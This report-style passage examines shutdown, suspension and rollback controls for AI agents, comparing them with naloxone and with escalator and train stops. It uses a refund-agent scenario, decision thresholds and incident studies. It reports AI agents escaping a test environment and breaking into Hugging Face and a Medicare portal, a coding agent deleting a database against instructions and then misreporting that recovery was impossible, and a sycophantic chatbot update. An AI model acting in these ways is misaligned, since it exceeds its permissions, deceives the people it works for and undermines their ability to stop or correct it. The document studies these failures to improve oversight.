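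The control also has to sit outside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the system the agent runs on. Typing "stop" into the chat window does not meet this standard because it only gives the model more text to interpret.

### What rollback restores, and what it can't

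Going back to an earlier version of a model changes what the system does next but doesn't repair the damage it has already done. Restoring data repairs that damage without removing its cause, so if a shop restores its customer records while a faulty agent is still running, the agent can spoil them again. The safe order is usually to stop the agent, fix the cause and then restore the data.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes the agent's own state, meaning its context and the information it has gathered, from the changes it has made to the outside world. If an agent has long-term memory, going back to last month's model may leave a false entry in that memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, found that rollback was the rarest capability, and that undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions was rarer still. Most of the systems kept no record linking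 a stored fact to the actions that followed from it, so someone who discovers that the fact is false has no list of actions to repair.

Engineers often can't reverse an AI agent's action and have to compensate for it instead. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a saved checkpoint, plus compensating actions for anything the agent has already done. For example, an agent that has sent a false notice can send a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats completed financial settlements as irreversible and describes an undo screen that marks the steps it cannot reverse. Without that warning, non-experts might reasonably assume that an "undo" button reverses everything.

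Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- Someone must have a full record of how it was before.
- The person restoring it must already have the power to put it back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

A leaked medical record fails the last condition, no matter how good the backups are. A sent payment usually fails the second condition, because the money is now in someone else's account. Even if the recipient returns it, the sender may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

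Many of the tools that agents use take irreversible actions. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools, of which 203 did more than read information. They put 115 of those 203 (57%) in their least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These draft ratings were made with AI help and may overstate how reversible the tools are. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 148, again with AI help, and moved 67 to a less reversible class and six to a more reversible one. The figures also don't measure how often agents use each kind of tool.

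Restoring data can itself cause damage, so it is a poor task to give a clerk in a hurry. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, another person edited it afterward, and restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions preserved both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to settle any overlap. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so nothing showed that the row had ever existed.

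Delaying the irreversible step is often better. Perez suggests holding some transfers before settlement, keeping deleted files recoverable for a time, and storing copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them. The agent could also ask a person before each risky action. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to old recordings of agents at work. It would have paused all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, but it would also have required approval about 1.6 times per ordinary task.

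### A shop's refund agent pays false claims

Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. One afternoon it starts accepting claims for goods that nobody has returned, and pays 100 false refunds an hour at £40 each. The shop holds every refund for an hour before the money leaves. (These details are invented, but the problem is realistic. Amla (2026), in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale*, describes a customer service agent that began approving refunds against company policy.)

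After three hours, a clerk notices refunds for items that the warehouse never received. The agent has approved 300 false refunds worth £12,000, of which £8,000 has been paid out and £4,000 is still on hold.

The clerk needs only two controls, and uses them before calling the shop's engineers. One suspends the agent's ability to pay refunds, so new claims wait for a member of staff while the agent keeps answering questions. The other freezes the payments on hold. The clerk doesn't need to know why the agent went wrong to do any of this.

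The engineers withdraw the agent's payment credentials, in case the clerk's button blocked only one route and the program starts issuing vouchers instead. Next they look for unfinished work, because, as Perez points out, a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and someone has to close each one. For example, a refund might have gone out without the system marking the claim as paid, so the customer could collect it twice. The engineers also save the logs before restarting anything.

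They can then separate honest claims from false ones and release the refunds for the honest ones. They correct the shop's records one by one, because a full restore would erase the afternoon's orders. They ask the payment company and the recipients to return the £8,000, which may not work. Finally, they look for the cause. If someone changed the agent's instructions, they put the old ones back. If the fault came with a new version of the model, they switch to the previous version, if the developer still offers it.

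The developer's main advantage is that it can see whether other customers have the same problem. If fraudsters have found wording that fools the model, the developer can block their accounts, filter their messages or move every customer back to an earlier version. But it can't see what is in the shop's warehouse or recover the money. Shutting down the model for everyone would disrupt many other businesses and do little for this shop once the clerk had suspended refunds.

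The aim is a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm and the work that relied on it can continue. Here, that means no payment goes out without a person's approval, honest customers can still get refunds, and the records and logs are intact. The service can be slower than before. Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should be able to maintain a defined minimum level of service during an AI stoppage, such as enough capacity to triage patients or authorise payments.

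Speed matters as much as the choice of control. Carlucci and colleagues warn that delayed monitoring or intervention can make an otherwise sound stop useless. In this shop, each half-hour of delay costs £2,000. Without the one-hour hold, the clerk's stop would have prevented future losses but saved none of the £12,000.

### Escalators, process plants, railways and AI agents

The refund agent is fairly safe to stop, but many systems are not. Perez describes four types of stop, which he calls paradigms. Real systems can combine features of several.

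An escalator is the simplest case. The danger is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. But a sudden stop can throw riders off balance, so some escalators use a slower "glide stop" when there is no emergency.

A process plant, such as a refinery, holds hot or reactive material under pressure. Cutting the power abruptly can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Under California's refinery rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one.

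Stopping one train affects the trains behind it. On modern British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver instead of braking, and the driver can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

The developer, the deployer and the companies that run the computers each control part of an AI agent's operation, and none of them can stop everything alone. Effects that have already spread to other systems remain after the agent stops. Some AI systems may also resist being stopped.

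Using naloxone is most like pressing the escalator button, and stopping a shop's refund agent is fairly similar. Stopping a hospital system that manages drug doses is more like shutting down a process plant, because staff need to know what the system was doing and take over in the right order. Stopping an agent that sends orders to another company's agent is like stopping a train on a busy line.

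Perez describes a rail disaster that shows why the state of a system after a shutdown matters. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air brakes slowly leaked, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down an AI system can likewise remove a safeguard that staff hadn't noticed, such as adjustments to a cold store's temperature every few minutes.

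The railways also came to treat silence as a warning. Under an 1898 rule book, a driver who heard a small warning charge explode on the track had to stop, then go on cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Mark Nitzberg, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described to Hall a similar control for AI chips, in which each chip would need a message every minute to keep running. This could suit a data centre running experiments, but on a hospital ward a broken connection could switch off a system that patients need.

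### Smaller steps than shutdown

Operators should have milder options than shutdown. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of restriction a developer can place on a model after release. Most have an equivalent for a deployer, as the last column shows for the refund agent.

| Restriction | Example for a developer | Equivalent for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| On users | Block some users, or keep access only for an approved list | Refuse claims from suspicious accounts |
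| On frequency | Limit requests per hour | Limit refunds per hour |
| On capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop the model from carrying out tasks itself | Let the agent recommend refunds but not pay them |
| On uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Send claims over £20 to staff |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model or cut its power | Switch the agent off |

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with two invented cases. In one, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and people use the extra capacity to run political destabilisation campaigns and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance for safety-critical work, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers bypass a model's filters and get instructions for making a dangerous virus. The company withdraws the model from everyone, including approved customers,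 because the attackers might break into those customers' accounts.

Full withdrawal is justified only when a narrower restriction would not contain the problem. It is much easier if customers have a fallback. When a company withdraws a model, it helps its safety-critical customers first, moving them to weaker systems or human operators. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could cost lives in some industries. Their scheme does not work for open-weight models, because the developer no longer controls access.

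Some restrictions should trigger automatically. A cap on refunds per hour works when no clerk is watching and can cut off a fault within seconds. People are more useful when the automatic limits miss a problem or the decision needs thought. Under the Singapore Consensus, developers should provide a range of steps from slowing an agent down to ending it, and deployers should decide when to use each one. Whoever controls the environment the agent works in, which for the refund agent is largely the shop, must also reverse the agent's effects where necessary.

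### How sure an operator needs to be

An operator rarely knows for certain that an emergency is real. Let p be the probability that it is. If the operator stops the system and the emergency is real, the stop averts a net loss of B. If there is no emergency, the stop is a wrongful activation and costs C. Stopping is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit is greater than the expected cost:

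pB > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the operator should act when

p > C / (C + B)

The numbers below are illustrative. Only the ratio of C to B matters, so each row can use its own units.

| Action | Cost if wrong (C) | Loss averted if right (B) | Act if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving naloxone | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Suspending refunds for an hour | £100 | £4,000 | 2.4% |
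| Shutting down a hospital AI system | 50 | 200 | 20% |

"If in doubt, use it" is good advice for naloxone but bad advice for shutting down a hospital's AI system. A helper who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of an opioid overdose should still give naloxone. A nurse who thinks there is the same chance that the AI system is malfunctioning should leave it on and ask someone.

Operators also need to know how often a warning sign is a false alarm. Suppose the refund agent goes wrong on 10 days out of 2,000. A suspicious run of refunds appears on 9 of those days, but also on 100 days when the agent is working properly. When the clerk sees one, the chance of a real fault is 9 in 109, or about 8%. About eleven in twelve suspensions will therefore be unnecessary. Suspending refunds is still justified, because over the 2,000 days the 100 false alarms cost £10,000 and the 9 correct stops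 save £36,000. A manager who treated every unnecessary stop as a mistake would discourage clerks from following this policy.

The same 8% chance would not justify shutting down the hospital system. But it could be enough if the hospital could suspend only the system's power to place orders, leaving its information on the screen. If this does 5 units of harm when unneeded and averts 150 when needed, the threshold falls to 5/155, or about 3%. Since 8% is above that, the nurse should suspend ordering.

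Full shutdown averts another 50 when right but causes another 45 when wrong. It is therefore the better choice only when the chance of a real emergency exceeds 45/(45 + 50), or 47%. Between 3% and 47%, the nurse should suspend orders and call for help. A good partial control lets non-experts act sensibly while they are still unsure.

Preparation also lowers the threshold for full shutdown. If the ward has practised working without the system, the harm from wrongly shutting it down might be 10 instead of 50, and the threshold would fall from 20% to about 5%. A slow or unreliable stop raises the threshold. If it averts only half the loss, B falls to 100 and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%.

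The rule has limits. It treats a small chance of a huge loss as equivalent to a smaller loss that is certain, but some people would accept a larger expected loss to avoid disaster. It also adds up losses that fall on different people. And nobody will calculate a probability during an emergency, so the deployer should do the calculations in advance and turn them into simple instructions, such as "if three refunds have no matching return, suspend payments".

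### Naloxone and AI tools, feature by feature

The table compares naloxone with three AI tools. The entries for AI are judgements about typical cases, and a particular system could differ.

| Feature | Naloxone | Suspending a refund agent's payments | Shutting down a hospital AI system | Restoring data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs | Little or no breathing, no response, pinpoint pupils | Refunds without returned goods, if someone checks | Odd advice or doses, which may need a clinician to spot | Wrong or missing records, often found late |
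| Time available | Minutes | Seconds for each payment, hours for the total loss | Seconds to hours | Usually hours or days |
| Harm if used wrongly | Almost none from the drug | Late refunds | Missed or delayed care | Loss of good work, perhaps unnoticed |
| Specificity | Acts only on opioids | Stops honest refunds too | Stops good advice along with bad | Can erase good changes along with bad |
| Duration | Can wear off within half an hour | Until someone lifts it, unless the program finds another route | Until someone restarts it | Lasting |
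| Follow-up care | Ambulance, and someone to stay | Engineers find the cause, and staff handle claims | Staff take over, and experts decide on restarting | Engineers and record owners check the result |

Naloxone's clearest advantage over AI shutdown tools is that the emergency is easier to recognise. The signs of an overdose are much the same everywhere, whereas AI failures vary between systems and many are gradual. Perez describes an assistant that drifts from its task through small, reasonable steps, none of which would justify stopping it. Software may be better than people at spotting failures. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. With such a monitor, a frontline operator would respond to an alarm instead of having to spot the fault unaided.

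The biggest difference between naloxone and a stop control is specificity. Naloxone does almost nothing to a person with no opioids in their body, but a stop control affects a working system as much as a faulty one. A deployer can only approximate naloxone's specificity by limiting the control to, for example, payments above a certain size or claims from one account.

Suspending an AI agent, like giving naloxone, leaves the cause in place. Withdrawing a faulty agent's credentials keeps it away from the bank account but doesn't repair it. Both measures need follow-up. With naloxone, the danger comes when the drug wears off, whereas a suspension normally lasts until someone lifts it. The risks are that someone lifts it too early, or that nobody lifts it and the harm from lost service builds up. A suspension that expired automatically would needlessly recreate naloxone's problem.

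The AI tool closest to naloxone is a button that suspends one agent's riskiest function and passes its work to people. It is quick and narrow, and does little harm if used by mistake. Freezing payments already on hold is nearly as close a match. For AI systems that control physical equipment, the best match may be an ordinary off switch. Perez imagines an agent letting an oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. He proposes that makers of such equipment fit a clearly marked manual control that starts a safe stop and needs no password. This works only where stopping the equipment is safe, so it would suit an oven better than a ventilator.

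Suspending a hospital system's automatic actions could be fairly similar to giving naloxone, if staff keep the information they need. Shutting the system down completely is less similar, because a mistaken shutdown could hurt patients. Rolling back a model also differs from giving naloxone, because it requires someone to know that the new version caused the fault and that the old one is safe. A clerk watching refunds would know neither. Stopping a developer's whole service, a network or a data centre affects people whom the frontline operator cannot see. Restoring data has the least in common with naloxone, since it is rarely urgent once the agent has stopped and a mistake can destroy good records without leaving a trace.

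## Who stopped harmful AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez examined 1,213 publicly recorded incidents in which an AI system caused harm and found that nobody stopped the system in 972 of them (80%). Companies, regulators and judges were responsible for most of the stops in the remaining incidents. The figures provide little information about frontline staff, but a few well-documented cases show when giving them a shutdown or rollback tool would have helped.

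### How two language models coded 1,400 incidents

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit. It collects reports of harm or near harm in which an AI system played a necessary part. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003, about half of them from 2024 or later.

Perez used 80 incidents to develop the coding instructions, then gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model read a summary and up to eight reports per incident, without seeing the other's answers. Screening removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm. For the rest, the models recorded what stopped the system, whether stopping it was feasible, and what was missing if there was no means to stop it.

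The coding questions were final before the models began. Perez settled the rules for resolving disagreements after both models had finished and after looking at their disagreements on 200 incidents, but before applying the rules to the whole set. That leaves some room for bias, so, to limit it, Perez made the last rule decide any remaining dispute against Perez's own argument.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
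|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A company's decision to withdraw or suspend it | 76 | 6.3% |
| A regulator's or government's order | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court order | 41 | 3.4% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 | 2.6% |

In a typical company decision, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. Regulators suspended a driverless car permit in California, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The categories don't separate frontline staff from the managers and engineers above them, so the table can't show how often a clerk or nurse was the first to act to stop a system.

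It is also unclear what counts as a stop. The coding rules exclude withdrawals made after the harm is complete. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall. The mall took its robots out of service within days, and the study records no stop. Yet the study does count Uber's 2018 suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. A looser definition would raise the share of incidents with a stop, perhaps by a lot.

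The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what, if anything, stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored a mediocre 0.46 and 0.32. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. The finding that 80% of incidents had no stop is still fairly robust, since the share was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout.

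### Whether anyone could have stopped them

The study found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, somebody had a way to stop it but did not use it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but something needed to do so was missing.

A stop was available in 580 incidents, and someone used it in 238 of them (41%). In NalPORS, a study that followed people with take-home naloxone, someone gave the drug in about nine in ten of the overdoses where a kit was present. The two figures aren't comparable, because NalPORS covered overdoses whatever their outcome, whereas an AI failure that someone stops early seldom becomes a recorded incident. The AI figure also counts legal powers that a regulator or judge might have used as available stops, and these are much slower than a nasal spray.

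Perez classified the gap in each of the 632 incidents as legal or technical. The gap was legal if the technology to stop the system existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make someone else use it, and technical if someone would first have had to build a way to stop the system.

| Type of harm or system | Legal gaps | Technical gaps | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
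| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Tools that only produce an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents and other autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in two ways. Overall, 80% of the gaps were legal, and Perez concludes that for most harms the problem is missing authority. That conclusion depends heavily on one coding rule. Both models were told to count harm from AI-made content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, and both cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If all 249 counted as technical gaps, the legal share would fall to 41%. As a check, Perez reversed only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the share fell to 68%.

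Giving frontline operators tools to stop AI systems would do little about the legal gaps. American courts, for example, used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts that heard challenges let its use continue. The courts could have stopped using it at any time, so a shutdown tool would have changed nothing. Such tools would also do little about deepfakes, because the operator is often the one causing the harm.

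The technical gaps are more promising, but few involve systems like a shop's refund agent. Among autonomous systems, 15 of the 30 technical gaps involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Of the 51 technical gaps with physical harm, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Often no employee is following these conversations, so none can step in to stop the system.

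People stopped autonomous systems in 32% of incidents and simpler systems in 18%. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. The two models were least reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist being stopped, but the snapshot ends in May 2026, and the best-documented break-ins by AI agents happened after that.

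### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although they were meant to be isolated from one another, and 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to a test run, and the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. After a second alarm on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and fixed the flaws they knew of, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached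 the internet through a different flaw. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

On 27 June, OpenAI's experts decided not to stop the test. The on-call team had an alarm, and the company could stop its own test at any time, but the responders did not understand what they were seeing. Another OpenAI team had noticed in May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people in charge of incident response still did not grasp how much this mattered. Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, which came from later runs, but keeping all such tests off until someone could explain the agents' behaviour probably would have.

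Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. Its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion roughly two days after it began. Staff closed the flaws, removed the intruder's access, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. When Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not yet know whose agents had carried out the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

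OpenAI received another alarm on 19 July about agents attacking its own systems, and it stopped the tests. After comparing evidence with Hugging Face on 20 July, it realised that its agents were probably responsible for the break-in. That was a week after the break-in and 23 days after the first alarm. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another copy running on 29 July.

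This is the best evidence from recorded AI incidents for giving people near the harm the means to stop an agent. As with naloxone, the people on the scene acted without the expert's cooperation. But they were security professionals, and they used control over their own computers rather than a button that switched off the AI, so a clerk could not have done the same.

Hugging Face did initially depend on developers in one way. Its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

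### The Australian Medicare portal

A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in Australia, and nobody noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An agent researching medical spending breaks into a Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
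| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date, after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |

Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the prime minister complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the slow disclosure, and that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

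A stop button at Services Australia would have been useless, because the agent had finished before anyone knew it was there. It could have helped someone at OpenAI watching the agent, but OpenAI only discovered the breach by reviewing billions of past runs. Faster reporting would have been more useful to the agency than any stop control. OpenAI took about four weeks to pass on what it knew, and then wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Meanwhile, the agency was running a portal with a serious flaw it did not know about.

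### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

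The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it published no specific security finding. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but argued that this bypass was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its reasons, so it is hard to judge whether this was a wrongful activation. Even if the concern was sound, the stop was far broader than the order required.

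Deployers had no say and almost no warning. GitHub (2026), which had just added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, suspended the model the same day and apologised to customers. It could still offer other Claude models, which the order did not cover. Security teams that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost a tool that had no equal substitute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it deprived defenders of the best models.

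The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, with a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

A frontline stop tool has no role in this case, since the deployers wanted to keep using the model. A fallback, such as GitHub's other models, helped them do without it. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it. Suddenly losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be more dangerous.

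### A model rollback and a restored database

The clearest example of a model rollback is OpenAI's reversal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025. The update made the chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily, including when they described harmful plans or false beliefs. According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday complaints and internal monitoring had convinced it that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a stopgap, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

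Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's formal tests and user trials looked good, so the company went ahead. People without technical knowledge spotted the fault within days, but only OpenAI could reverse the update. A business could have told its staff to stop using ChatGPT, but a way to stay on the old version would have been more useful.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, used a rollback tool to undo damage done by an AI coding agent. He was building an application for his business with the agent, made by the company Replit, and describing his progress in public posts. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, although he had instructed it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that Replit's rollback function could not recover the data. Lemkin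 tried it anyway and got the records back. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began keeping test databases separate from live ones.

Jason Lemkin's recovery of the data that Replit's agent deleted is close to the ideal for frontline rollback. He wasn't a professional programmer, but he saw the damage almost at once and could repair it without waiting for Replit's engineers. The main obstacle was the agent's false report that the data couldn't be restored, which a less stubborn user might have believed. Instructions for restoring data should therefore come from a source other than the agent that destroyed it.

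Rollback worked because the data belonged to Lemkin and Replit still had a copy. In a case from August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian government's cyber security agency reported that the assistant could not reverse these changes (ASD, 2026). The user could not change the gym's records either, so only the gym could put the other customer back.

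### Failures of detection, authority and capacity

| Case | Detection | Authority to stop | Capacity to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, inside OpenAI | Alarm on 27 June, but staff misjudged it | Yes | Yes |
| The same agents, at Hugging Face | Within about two days | Yes, over its own systems | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Failed until long afterwards | Not tested | Not tested |
| Anthropic's two models | The danger is in dispute | The government had it, deployers did not | Too blunt |
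| ChatGPT update | Users noticed within days | OpenAI only | OpenAI only |
| Lemkin's database | Almost immediate | Yes | Yes |

Failures of detection or judgement caused the worst delays in these cases, whereas missing legal authority is the most common problem in Perez's data. This is mostly because the two sets contain different kinds of incident. Perez's data consist largely of deepfakes, misinformation and biased decisions, where outsiders want to stop a system and its owner doesn't. In the cases above, companies mostly wanted to stop their own systems, or an intruder in them, once they understood what was happening. Deployers who use AI agents will usually be in that position too, but six well-known cases are too few to show which failure is most common among such deployers.

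Local tools helped when whoever had them could see the damage and controlled what was damaged, as Hugging Face and Lemkin did. Services Australia controlled its portal but did not see the damage, while ChatGPT's users saw the fault but could not restore the old model. With naloxone, both conditions are nearly always met, because the person who notices the overdose is next to the patient.

### The stops that leave no record

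Incident records leave out most successful stops. If a clerk suspends an AI refund agent after two odd payments, nothing newsworthy happens and nobody reports it. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms but doesn't label them consistently, so Perez could not count them.

Leaving out faults that people stopped before they caused harm could greatly distort the figures. Suppose AI systems develop 1,000 serious faults, and frontline staff stop 900 of them before any harm occurs. The other 100 cause harm and enter the database, and someone eventually stops 20 of those. The database would show a stop rate of 20%, although people had stopped 92% of all the faults. Nobody knows whether the real numbers are close to these, but Perez's results can't rule them out.

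AI incidents enter a database because something went wrong, so these records overstate failure, whereas reports from people who refill naloxone kits probably overstate success.

Official reporting will not fill the gap in incident records soon. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention and tests them on ten cases. It finds that EU and California rules mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. The rules also assess each incident separately, so they miss harm that builds up from many small events. For example, the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexual deepfakes an hour at the peak of one episode, and assessing each image separately would understate the harm.

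Needless stops are also missing, because people who catalogue harm from AI have little reason to include a working system that someone switched off by mistake. Anthropic's withdrawal drew attention only because it affected so many people. Incident records therefore can't show how often frontline staff would misuse a stop control, or what the consequences would be.

Aviation has a partial solution. International rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, as Gomez and colleagues point out. A deployer could do something similar by logging every use of its stop controls, including false alarms, and any faults that staff noticed but did not stop.

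## How people use, misuse and come to rely on stop controls

Hardly anyone outside the technology industry has had a button that stops an AI system, so there is little direct evidence of how clerks or nurses would use one. People have had stop controls on escalators, trains and assembly lines for much longer. They sometimes fail to use these controls in an emergency, or use them to stop a machine that is working properly.

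### A death on an escalator in Somerville

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

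Pressing the button required no permission, training or diagnosis. The riders may have thought the man was drunk, or not known the button was there, but nobody has established why they didn't press it. The two who pulled at him are the most troubling case, because they noticed he needed help and still didn't use the tool that would have worked.

Riders have pressed the stop button in other accidents. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the same escalator caught another rider's clothing in late July 2026, and the person ahead pressed the button. The rider escaped with a hand injury. The transit authority had run a campaign about the buttons since the death, but one rescue can't show that the campaign worked. Passengers had also pressed the button in two earlier accidents at Boston's Back Bay station, according to NBC10 Boston and CBS News.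 Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The failure in Somerville was therefore probably unusual, but it shows that making a stop control visible and easy to use is sometimes not enough.

Nearby staff can help stop an escalator. In Washington, a station manager shut one down about 57 seconds after someone fell on it, according to *2026.06.05 Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), a report by WMSC, the city's rail safety commission. Riders can also prepare by looking for the stop buttons at the top and bottom before stepping on, as the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises. This quick check might have saved a life in Somerville.

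Making an escalator's stop button obvious also makes it easier to misuse, and Perez warns that a needless emergency stop can injure riders. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Hiding an emergency control from people who may need it is a poor way to prevent pranks. Still, the number of injuries that secrecy prevented is unknown, because Perez gives no count of injuries from needless stops.

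### Train alarms, aborted landings and assembly lines

Railways have better figures on misuse. Greater Anglia, a train company in the east of England, recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, according to Perez. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. The figures leave out genuine alarms, so they don't show what share of uses was malicious. British railways have long threatened to fine offenders (the penalty marked on a 1933 train's alarm handle was £5), but this has not ended the misuse.

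Restarting a system can be harder than stopping it. Boston's transit authority said a Red Line train broke down after someone on board pulled an emergency lever. Staff worked on the fault for more than 45 minutes before a second train pushed the disabled one away. Passengers suffered on crowded platforms, whether or not the person had a good reason to pull the lever.

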